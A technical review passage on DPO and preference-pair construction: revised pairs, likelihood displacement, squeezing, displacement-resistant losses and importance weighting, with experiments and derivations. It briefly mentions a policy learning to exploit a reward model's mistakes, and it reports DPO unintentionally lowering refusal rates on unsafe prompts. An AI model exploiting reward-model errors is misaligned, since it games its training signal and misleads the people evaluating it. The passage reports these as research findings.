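PACE's second proposition is the bound discussed earlier, in which the drift needed to learn a solution grows with the logarithm of the number of samples it took to find. On Llama, the divergence from the reference model rose from 0.0031 with 2 samples to 0.0071 with 16, and was 0.0029 for PACE. Most of PACE's pairs on Llama were ordinary ones, so a result close to that of 2 samples is expected and doesn't show that corrections are closer to the policy than samples are. The run with 16 samples also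 took many more training steps, which by itself increases drift. A measurement on Qwen3-4B with equal numbers of pairs would be more informative, because most of PACE's pairs there were refined.

Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, come closer to testing distance itself. They trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to stop describing things that aren't there. GPT-4V, a stronger model, compared LLaVA's answer with a reference answer and wrote a short hint, such as to look again at an object's colour. LLaVA then answered again with the hint in its prompt. Zhao and Li used the new answer as the chosen one and the first answer as the rejected one.

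The table shows how often answers on the AMBER benchmark contained an invented detail, for the full method and three variants.

| Variant | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| Reference answer as the chosen one | 16.1% | 17.7% |
| No hint | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Hint, but without the two extra losses | 13.7% | 13.8% |

The reference answers, which came from other models, did worse as chosen answers than LLaVA's own attempts with a hint, as one would expect if distance from the policy hurts training. The hints helped too, but so did two additional losses. One trains the model to answer without the hint the way it would with it, and the other keeps the reference answers probable. Removing both losses cancels most of the hint's advantage on the smaller model. The 7B model's result is also close to the 11.6% that the earlier method OPA-DPO achieved on the same model.

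Zhao and Li call their pairs on-policy because LLaVA wrote both answers. Under the strict definition they aren't, because the prompt for the chosen answer included a hint that the model won't have when it is used. Their theoretical argument has the same mismatch, since it derives a larger preference margin by scoring the chosen answer with the hint, but the DPO loss they train on scores it without the hint.

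They also want the two answers in a pair to differ more, and they measured an average KL divergence between the chosen and rejected answers of 0.293 with hints, compared with 0.172 for two ordinary samples. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues want the answers to differ less. The two views are compatible if the extra difference lies mostly in the corrected facts, but the average divergence doesn't show where the answers differ. The results do suggest that a pair can be useful even if its answers don't share most of their wording.

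Distant answers also seem to do harm when a model only imitates them. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama to imitate PACE's corrections, with no rejected answers, accuracy fell from 17.9% to 11.0%. The policy had written these corrections itself, but it had been given the correct result and a failed attempt. Information mismatch is a plausible cause, although faulty reasoning in the corrections could have the same effect.

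### Edited answers in laboratory pipelines

Meta used human edits to train its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators picked the better of two answers and could then improve it, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. The edited answer ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one. Meta also discarded pairs with similar answers, so it aimed for a clear gap in quality, whereas CLAIR aims for the smallest possible change. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues make the same observation about Meta's process.

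Meta also used refinement in supervised training, where the model imitates good answers, with no rejected ones. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own programming solutions didn't help, and sometimes made it worse, until Meta began running the code. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

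In another case, Meta kept only programming answers that earlier Llama models rated as both correct and well written. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter removed too many hard prompts. Meta then revised the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed, which restored the balance between quality and difficulty. Refinement helped here by supplying good answers to prompts that would otherwise have dropped out of the data.

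*HelpSteer3* (2025) avoids the information mismatch by using human edits to train a separate editing model, which takes the prompt, a draft and written feedback as input. In use, the editing model again receives a draft and feedback, so it has the same kind of information as in training. Another model checked that each human edit addressed the feedback.

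## Measurements of probabilities during training

The experiments so far compare models after training. Other researchers have tracked the probabilities of particular answers during DPO, which helps explain why some pairs are more useful for training than others. They often find that the chosen answer becomes less likely. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 20 nats and the rejected one's by 50, the loss is the same as if the chosen answer's had risen by 30 nats and the rejected one's had not changed.

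### Chosen answers that lose probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss falls during training but the average log-probability of the chosen answers ends up lower than it began. The lost probability has to go to other answers. Displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

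Their smallest test used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with a single token as the answer. After supervised training on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the chosen token's probability before and after its largest fall, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
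| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and variants of "Sure" |

The largest fall in probability was harmless because Llama's answer still expressed agreement, with only different capitalization or a space in front. The catastrophic cases are those where the two answers mean nearly the same thing.

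Razin and colleagues trace this to the model's last layer, which holds a vector for each token. The inner product of that vector with the network's hidden state is the token's logit, the score that the softmax turns into a probability. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. In an invented example, the vectors are (1, 0) for the chosen token "No", (2, 1) for the rejected token "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". The chosen vector minus the rejected one is (−1, −1), and a step of that size lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, while raising that of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities were 80%, 5% and 15%, they become 42%, 0.4% and 58%. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" is now the most likely token. Real training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which helps the chosen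 token, so whether its probability falls depends on which effect is larger.

The same thing happened with whole answers. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as preferred over compliance. For over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred one. DPO on these pairs cut Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to teach refusal. Every answer came from the model being trained, so on-policy sampling did not prevent the drop. When they trained instead on human-labelled answers from a variety of other models, the chosen answers became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop.

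Some fall in probability is unavoidable, however. For plain samples from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

which is never positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument along these lines that DPO inevitably makes chosen answers less likely. That goes too far, because chosen answers are not plain samples. If they come from a distribution $q$, their average log-probability can rise by up to $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and by more on training texts that the model memorises. This limit is only 1.84 nats for the best of 16 samples, while revisions have no fixed limit. A small fall on ordinary pairs therefore says little about the quality of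 training, while a fall on revised pairs is a stronger sign that the policy isn't learning the revisions.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, asked where the lost probability goes. Their explanation starts from the softmax, which exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total. A gradient step that makes one answer less likely lowers its logit and raises every other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's own current probability, so the answers that are already likely gain the most.

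Suppose the policy has written "30 pens cost" and continues with 120 euros 70% of the time, 24 euros 20%, the correct 20 euros 9% and 180 euros 1%. A training pair rejects 180. With a step size of 1, the logit of 180 falls by 0.99, and the logits of 120, 24 and 20 rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09. Exponentiating these changes multiplies the probabilities of 120, 24, 20 and 180 by 2.01, 1.22, 1.09 and 0.37. The results add up to 1.76, and dividing by that total leaves the correct answer at 5.6%. It has lost 3.4 percentage points, although the rejected answer started with a probability of only 1%. The only answer to gain is 120, which rises to about 80%.

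| Answer | Before | 180 pushed down | 120 pushed down | 20 pushed up and 180 down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 euros | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% | 61.0% |
| 24 euros | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% | 17.4% |
| 20 euros (correct) | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% | 21.3% |
| 180 euros | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

By contrast, rejecting the policy's usual mistake raises the probability of the correct answer. The last column shows a complete DPO step, in which both answers follow the same prefix. The side effects of raising one answer and lowering the other cancel, so only the logits of 20 and 180 change, and the correct answer becomes more probable.

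Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation. Squeezing therefore matters mainly after the two answers diverge. Each later token of the rejected answer follows a prefix that the chosen answer doesn't contain, so no upward push exactly offsets the downward one. The change spreads to other prefixes because the network uses the same parameters for all of them.

To look for the effect, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the chosen and rejected answers to 500 of the prompts, along with paraphrases, answers to other questions and random sentences. Under DPO all of these eventually became less likely. The chosen answers fell more slowly than their paraphrases, and the rejected ones faster than theirs, so DPO was pushing the chosen answers up and the rejected ones down, but something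 else was making all the tracked text less likely. The most likely token at each position of the chosen answer kept gaining probability, and the summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Most pipelines use far fewer passes, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect.

To make the rejected answers more likely before DPO pushed them down, they first trained Qwen1.5-1.8B to imitate both answers in each pair, then ran DPO as usual. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one trained to imitate only the chosen answers, with a win rate of 47%. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. DPO also squeezed other answers less, as the theory predicts.

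Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, extended the theory and tracked the probabilities of chosen, rejected and most likely answers in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. Their method perturbs the output layer before computing each update, which dampens changes in the directions where the loss curves most. It raised the probabilities of the chosen answers and stopped those of the most likely answers from rising. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes squeezing in models that read images, and attributes it to rejected answers that are already improbable under the model. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the effect strengthens as training continues because the rejected answers become less likely.

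Yan and colleagues offer a different derivation. They show that the loss is more sensitive to the rejected answer's probability than to the chosen one's by a factor of $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$, which grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. But training changes probabilities only through the logits, and the loss is always equally sensitive to the two answers' log-probabilities, so the softmax argument is the sounder explanation.

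In a toy model with 4 prompts and 10 possible answers, on-policy answers started at a probability of 0.12 and off-policy ones at 0.02. When both the chosen and rejected answers were on-policy, the best answer's probability peaked at about 0.6, and relatively little probability shifted to answers outside the data. When Baichuan2 was trained on mathematics, the rejected answers also lost probability most slowly if both the chosen and rejected answers were on-policy.

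At the start of a round, most search pipelines avoid the worst case for squeezing, in which the rejected answer is unlikely under the policy. The worst of $N$ samples, a rejected step in a tree and an unrevised draft all come from the policy, so they are seldom unlikely. Squeezing is a greater risk when pairs are stale, as in long rounds or in pipelines that reuse old pairs from a buffer. It could also affect methods such as ARIES, in which the rejected answer can be a bad revision. The theory is therefore more relevant to the source of the rejected answers than to whether a search found the chosen ones.

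### The conflict over similar pairs

Razin and colleagues conclude that developers should choose pairs whose two answers are clearly distinct. This seems to contradict the earlier experiments, in which training on minimal revisions worked better than training on fresh answers from the same stronger model, and shared prefixes helped most when the two answers were almost equally good.

Training on a pair of similar answers can make the chosen one less likely. Suppose a revision corrects one number and keeps the rest of the draft. A later word that appears in both versions has a probability of 95% after the correction and 50% after the error. The upward push on a token's logit is proportional to one minus its probability, so the word gets an upward push of 0.05 in the chosen answer and a downward push of 0.5 in the rejected one. If the network represents the two contexts as 80% alike, four fifths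 of the downward push carries over to the chosen answer. The net effect there is $0.05-0.4=-0.35$, so the word becomes less likely even though the revision kept it. If the word is almost certain in both contexts, both pushes are close to zero and its probability barely changes.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers blame similar pairs for displacement but measure similarity in different ways. The experiments on revisions and on SPAR compared texts, for instance by the share of tokens in common. Razin and colleagues compare the network's internal representations. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers, their centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

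$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports experiments that trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on separate sets of 512 preference pairs from a public dataset. The pairs were grouped by CHES score, which measures how similar the model's hidden embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers are. Chosen answers gained probability at low scores and lost more of it as scores rose. Grouping the pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, predicted almost nothing, because chosen answers gained probability in nearly every group.

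CHES is an unusual measure of similarity because identical answers score exactly zero, and a pair of different answers can score higher if the rejected one is longer. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, the score would be the chosen answer's length times the rejected answer's extra length. Preferring a 120-token revision to its 100-token draft would then score −2,400, and preferring the draft would score +2,000, however many words the two shared. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs in real data often had longer rejected answers. Many revisions are longer than their drafts, so pairs with very similar text may count as distinct under CHES. Length may also explain some of the measure's predictive success, because a longer chosen answer has more tokens whose log-probabilities can rise.

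The experiment on unsafe prompts used a length-corrected version of the score. Pairs of two refusals, or of two compliant answers, tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals.

The best available way to reconcile the claims that close pairs teach best and that distinct pairs are safer is to take closeness as referring to irrelevant features and distinctness as referring to the quality being taught. Two refusals are alike in that quality, so which one is preferred is nearly arbitrary. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke the ties at random. A good revision differs from its draft in the quality being taught and matches it in everything else.

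Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to similar pairs in *P²-DPO*, which studies models that answer questions about images. They argue that if both answers draw on the same visual evidence, the gradients for the parameters that handle vision largely cancel. Close pairs are attractive because of this same cancellation, which removes whatever the two answers share. It does harm only if the shared part includes the skill that needs to improve. If a model misreads an image, for example, two answers based on the same misreading may differ only in wording.

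The choice of loss also matters. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues replaced DPO with APO-zero, which separately raises the probability of the chosen answer, models trained on revised pairs scored higher on both tests, while models trained on pairs of Llama's own answers scored slightly lower. CH-Wang and colleagues also avoided DPO for their successive edits because it could fail badly on them. These results fit the idea that close pairs are useful for training, but that plain DPO loses some of the benefit by letting the probability of the chosen answer fall. A direct test would be to train on minimal edits and on looser pairs with each loss, and measure accuracy and the probability of the chosen answers.

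### Losses that hold up the chosen answer

The simplest safeguard is to add an imitation term, $-\alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, to the DPO loss. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, this term prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering the pairs raised refusals further. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppressed displacement, leaving only a temporary dip, but does not test whether displacement would have occurred without it.

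The weight $\alpha$ is hard to set. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the total upward push on the chosen answer is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)+\alpha$. With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the imitation term starts out 20 times as strong as DPO's own push, and the ratio grows as the pair separates. Training then comes close to plain imitation, which is a risk for searched answers because Llama became much less accurate when it only imitated PACE's corrections.

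DPO-Positive applies a penalty only when the chosen answer falls below its probability under the reference model. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, used it to train a Polish language model on about 72,000 pairs, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}-\lambda\max\!\left(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)}\right)\right)$$

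At their settings of $\beta=0.05$ and $\lambda=2.5$, it takes a fall of 51 nats in the rejected answer's log-probability to offset a fall of 1 nat in the chosen answer's. Under plain DPO, it takes a fall of 1 nat. Ociepa and colleagues say that earlier studies found the largest benefit on pairs with small edit distances, which is where we would expect trouble from the calculation above. Cho and colleagues object that the loss can still approach its minimum if training drives the rejected answer's probability to zero without making the chosen answer more likely.

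Their own method, Bounded-DPO, removes that route. Its loss replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of $\lambda$ parts policy and $1-\lambda$ parts reference model. Once the reference model's share dominates the mixture, pushing the rejected answer's probability down further barely reduces the loss. With a single pair and a steadily falling loss, the chosen answer's probability can never drop below $1-\lambda$ times its initial value, or half of it when $\lambda=0.5$. This guarantee is weak for a revision that the policy would almost never write, since its probability is tiny to begin with, but the loss also keeps pushing the chosen answer's probability up.

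Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, attribute displacement to the KL penalty itself. They prove that minimising the DPO loss is also consistent with a problem that penalises drift only on answers in the data. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, every optimum of that problem reduces the probability of the answers in the data to at most 37% of its initial value. The figure is $1/e$, the value of $t$ at which $t\log t$, the function that defines the KL divergence, is lowest. Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts for four epochs, and report that SquaredPO reduced displacement while performing about as well as DPO.

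SquaredPO has a serious drawback for answers found by search. Its implicit reward is $\beta\,(\log t)/t$, where $t$ is the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. This peaks at $t=e\approx2.7$, and raising the chosen answer's probability further makes the loss worse. If the policy initially writes a revision once in 200 attempts, the loss would stop favoring increases in its probability at about once in 74. The policy might still learn that kind of answer from many different wordings, but the loss protects chosen answers partly by discouraging large changes in either direction.

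Another option is to lower the probability of rejected answers less strongly, as *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* proposes. Removing this downward push altogether may be unwise. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates it from the upward push on preferred answers and suggests that it may help explain why DPO generalises better than imitation.

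### Whether unlikely chosen answers receive a gradient

Zhang and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that DPO learns almost nothing from a chosen answer that the reference model is very unlikely to produce. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w=\beta\log(\pi(y_w)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w))$. They argue that as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)$ approaches zero, $\hat r_w$ goes to infinity and the weight goes to zero, so the most informative examples have no effect.

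This holds only if the policy's own probability for the answer stays fixed while the reference model's shrinks. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the weight is one half for every pair, however rare its answers. The rest of the gradient is, if anything, larger for unlikely answers. The upward push on a chosen token's logit is 0.99 when the token has a probability of 1%, and 0.01 when it has a probability of 99%.

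They also argue that the KL penalty makes such answers impossible to learn, but for a language model that penalty is finite and grows only slowly as answers get rarer.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the weight depends on how far training has separated the pair, not on how likely the chosen answer has become. Suppose a revision has a log-probability of −160 and would need to reach −100 before the policy was at all likely to write something close to it. At $\beta=0.1$, with the rejected answer unchanged, the weight would fall from 50% to 0.2% by the time the revision reached −100. An answer that started out likelier would need a smaller increase and would keep more of its weight. The problem is milder for kinds of answer than for exact texts. Raising the probability of a kind of answer from one in a million to 50% takes 13 nats, which leaves a weight of 21%.

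The weight can also shrink just because the rejected answer becomes less likely. If the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 60 nats while the revision's stays the same, the weight again drops to 0.2%, and DPO nearly stops training on the pair before the policy has learned the revision.

Zhang and colleagues' argument also applies to their own pairs. They call the pairs on-policy because the model writes both answers, but for one type of pair it writes the chosen answer when given an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the image. The model then has to learn that answer from the original image alone, and it may be much less likely to give that answer without the crop.

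## Trials of reweighting the training pairs

If searched pairs cause trouble because answers appear in the wrong proportions, developers could keep the pairs and change how much each one counts, a method called importance weighting. The training program multiplies the loss on each pair by a density ratio, so that data from one source can stand in for data from another. The method is exact in theory, but the exact weights for whole answers vary so much that most trials have used a far weaker correction.

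### The correct weight for a pair

Suppose a source draws both answers in a pair independently from $q$, and we want the average loss $\ell$ over pairs that the policy would write. Multiplying and dividing by the source's probabilities gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim q}[w\,\ell],\qquad w=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{q(y_1\mid x)\,q(y_2\mid x)}$$

In the derivation by Ackermann and colleagues, the probability of the label cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. This works only if the same two texts would get the same label from either source.

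For example, suppose the source answers correctly 80% of the time and the policy 20%. Each correct answer multiplies a pair's weight by 0.25, and each wrong one multiplies it by 4. A pair with one of each has a weight of 1, a pair of wrong answers 16, and a pair of correct answers about 0.06. After weighting, 32% of the data are mixed pairs, 64% are pairs of wrong answers and 4% are pairs of correct ones, as if the policy had written the answers.

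The formula requires computing both $\pi$ and $q$ for every answer. The source must also have some chance of giving every answer that the policy might give, a condition that language models meet only formally. Finally, the ratios must stay moderate, or a few pairs with huge weights will determine the result.

### Why the exact weights are unusable

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences multiply. If the policy gives every token 1.1 times the source's probability, a 200-token answer gets a weight of $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. If the factor is 0.9, the weight is less than one billionth.

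In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below, but the variance still grows exponentially with length. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate it in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* for the case where the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $t$ tokens the variance of the weight is $e^{t\sigma^2}-1$. With $\sigma=0.1$, most token ratios are within about 10% of 1, yet the weight of a pair of 200-token answers (400 tokens in total) has a variance of about 54. Dividing the number of pairs by one plus the variance gives the effective size of the dataset, so 60,000 weighted pairs would be worth about 1,100 unweighted ones, or less than one if each answer had 1,000 tokens.

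Developers therefore accept some bias in return for less variance, a trade that *EPIC* (2026) describes for several reinforcement learning methods. One way is to clip the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) shows that, when the answer is a single token, the resulting bias in the gradient is at most proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y\max\big(0,\;|\pi(y\mid x)-q(y\mid x)|-c\,q(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

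where $c$ is the width of the range on each side of 1. Tokens whose ratio lies within the range add nothing to the bias, and the others add only the excess. For searched answers the excess can be nearly the whole difference. If the search returns an answer with probability 0.1 and the policy gives it with probability $10^{-6}$, the correct weight is $10^{-5}$. Clipping it to 0.8 makes it 80,000 times too large.

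Flattening, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000, raises the weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With $\eta=0.01$, a weight of 190 million becomes 1.2. The weighted data follow a distribution proportional to $q^{1-\eta}\pi^{\eta}$, which is almost the same as $q$ when $\eta=0.01$.

A third compromise is to multiply each token's gradient by the ratio for that token alone. This avoids the long product but ignores how likely the policy was to reach the prefix. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. It combines token ratios with clipping. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that without clipping, GRPO's gradient on off-policy data became about 200 times as large. With clipping, it was almost the same size as the on-policy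 gradient, but much of the bias remained, as its direction still differed by 47 degrees.

### Reweighting the data for a reward model

Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model fitted to the initial policy's answers is generally not the best one for a later policy. Their remedy is Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, which works in stages. The initial policy generates pairs of answers, a judge labels them, and a reward model is trained on them. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on 100,000 answers. Next, the method retrains the reward model on the original pairs, weighting each according to how likely the new policy is to generate it. The new policy becomes the reference model for the KL penalty in the next stage of reinforcement learning. The later stages need no new preference labels.

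Ackermann and colleagues also prove a bound on the retrained model's error. Suppose there are $n$ pairs, no weight exceeds $W$, and the loss on a pair never exceeds $C$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's loss on the new policy's answers exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_n+C\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the reward model could fit random labels on $n$ pairs. The bound falls to zero as the number of pairs grows, which unweighted training can't guarantee. But it is $W$ times the bound for ordinary training without mismatch. Since the last term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, offsetting a largest weight of 100 takes 10,000 times as many pairs.

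One trial used exact weights on a toy problem in which an action is a point in the plane. The reward model had only four hidden units, too few to fit a bumpy reward everywhere. Reweighting made the model accurate near the current policy. After three stages the policy was close to the best possible, while ordinary PPO stopped improving.

For language models, they capped and flattened the weights. If $r$ is the exact ratio for a pair, the formula is

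$$w=\left(\frac{r}{0.9+0.1\,r}\right)^{0.001}$$

With an exponent of 0.001, the weight can't exceed 1.002, and a pair that the new policy is a billion times less likely to write still gets a weight of 0.98. Ackermann and colleagues compare this exponent to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, but for their 106-token answers, the geometric mean would correspond to an exponent about nine times as large.

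The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat reference answers. The judge was a large reward model that had also labelled the training pairs.

| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, summaries | Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Pythia 6.9B, summaries | Pythia 1B, chat | Qwen 1.5B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
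| WPO (described below) | 47.0% | 77.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Corrected reward model, three stages | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

The full method did best throughout, but the nearly constant weights probably contributed little. In a single run with Pythia 1B on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Updating the reference model for the KL penalty while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Varying the exponent between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4%, with no clear trend.

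Retraining may also help regardless of the weights, because a new reward model makes partly different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the old model's mistakes gains less from them. Retraining with every weight set to 1 would separate this effect from that of the weights.

### Weighting DPO by the policy's own probabilities

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the DPO loss on each training pair by $\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$, the product of the policy's probabilities for the two answers. The weight comes from a thought experiment. If the policy kept generating pairs of answers forever, and we kept only the pairs that are also in the dataset, each dataset pair would appear in proportion to this product.

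The product leaves out how likely the source was to give each answer. Ackermann and colleagues point out that it is a true correction only if the source was equally likely to give every answer. Suppose the policy solves a problem by algebra half the time and with a diagram half the time, in many equally likely wordings. A source that prefers algebra supplies 90 solutions that use algebra and 10 that use a diagram, all worded differently. WPO gives all 100 the same weight because they are equally likely under the policy, so algebra keeps 90% of the total weight, while a true correction would give it half.

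The raw product would also vary enormously, so Zhou and colleagues replace each answer's probability with an average per token and adjust for the policy's confidence:

$$w(y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The denominator is the average probability of a token that the policy would sample after the same prefix. The policy's own answers therefore get weights near 1 even where it is uncertain. If every token in a 200-token answer is a fifth as likely as that average, the answer gets a weight of 0.2 instead of $0.2^{200}$.

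The trials used about 63,000 public pairs of answers written by other models and, separately, hybrid data that also included the policy's own answers. The table gives length-corrected chat win rates with standard deviations over five runs.

| Data and loss | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| Public pairs, DPO | 20.6 ± 0.7% | 28.2 ± 0.5% |
| Public pairs, WPO | 24.4 ± 1.4% | 33.8 ± 1.3% |
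| Hybrid data, DPO | 37.9 ± 1.2% | 44.2 ± 1.2% |
| Hybrid data, WPO | 42.0 ± 1.7% | 45.8 ± 1.3% |

Reweighting public pairs added 3.8 points for Mistral and 5.6 for Llama but barely changed scores on a second chat benchmark, MT-Bench. Switching to hybrid data raised plain DPO's score by 16 to 17 points, several times the gain from reweighting, though the new data may also have been better in other ways.

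WPO may help, even though it isn't a true correction for the distribution mismatch. It gives little weight to pairs whose rejected answer is already unlikely, which are the pairs where the squeezing effect is strongest. It also takes smaller steps on average, which may help by itself.

If squeezing is the main reason, WPO should have little effect when the policy wrote the rejected answers. The evidence so far fits this. Ackermann and colleagues had the initial policy write both answers, and in the table above WPO is ahead of DPO in three columns and behind in three. They nevertheless describe WPO's improvement over DPO as consistent.

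Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, tested WPO on pairs more like those from refinement. They trained two speech models on pairs in which the chosen answer was a recording or a stronger model's speech, and the rejected answer was the trained model's own speech. When training used the full expert answers from the start, WPO produced fewer word errors than DPO in only three of eight comparisons. Where the two differed most, DPO raised one model's error rate from 9.5% to 18.1%, and WPO raised it to 13.0%. APO-zero produced fewer errors than both in six of the eight. These are single results without error ranges, but they don't suggest that WPO's weights reliably make distant chosen answers easier to learn from.

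### What correct weights would do to search results

Even when developers can compute the correct weights, applying them removes much of what the search adds, because the rare answers developers ran the search to find get almost no weight. If the policy gives a kind of answer once in a million attempts and the search returns it one time in ten, each of these answers gets a weight of $10^{-5}$. A hundred thousand of them would then count as much as one unweighted answer.

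For best-of-N, the weight for a winning answer is the inverse of the density ratio given earlier. With $N=16$, the weight is 1/16 for the best answers, 0.3 for one at the 90th percentile and about 2,000 for a median one, and it has no useful upper limit for worse answers. A developer who wants to train on answers in the policy's own proportions can more easily use unselected samples.

Nobody can compute $q(y\mid x)$ for refined answers, as explained earlier, but developers can instead divide by $\rho(y\mid x,d,k)$, the reviser's probability of the answer given the draft and critique it read. In principle this also gives the right average, because $\rho$ cancels for each draft and critique separately. But the policy's probability is usually a tiny fraction of the reviser's, so almost every weight is close to zero and the average depends on revisions that almost never occur.

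If the pipeline always labels the revision as chosen, correct weights would erase the training signal. As shown earlier, when chosen and rejected answers are independent, such labels act like a reward of $\log(q_w/q_l)$. Weighting makes the chosen answers follow the policy's distribution, which the rejected drafts already follow, so the reward becomes zero for every answer. The result is the same as pairing ordinary answers and picking the winners at random.

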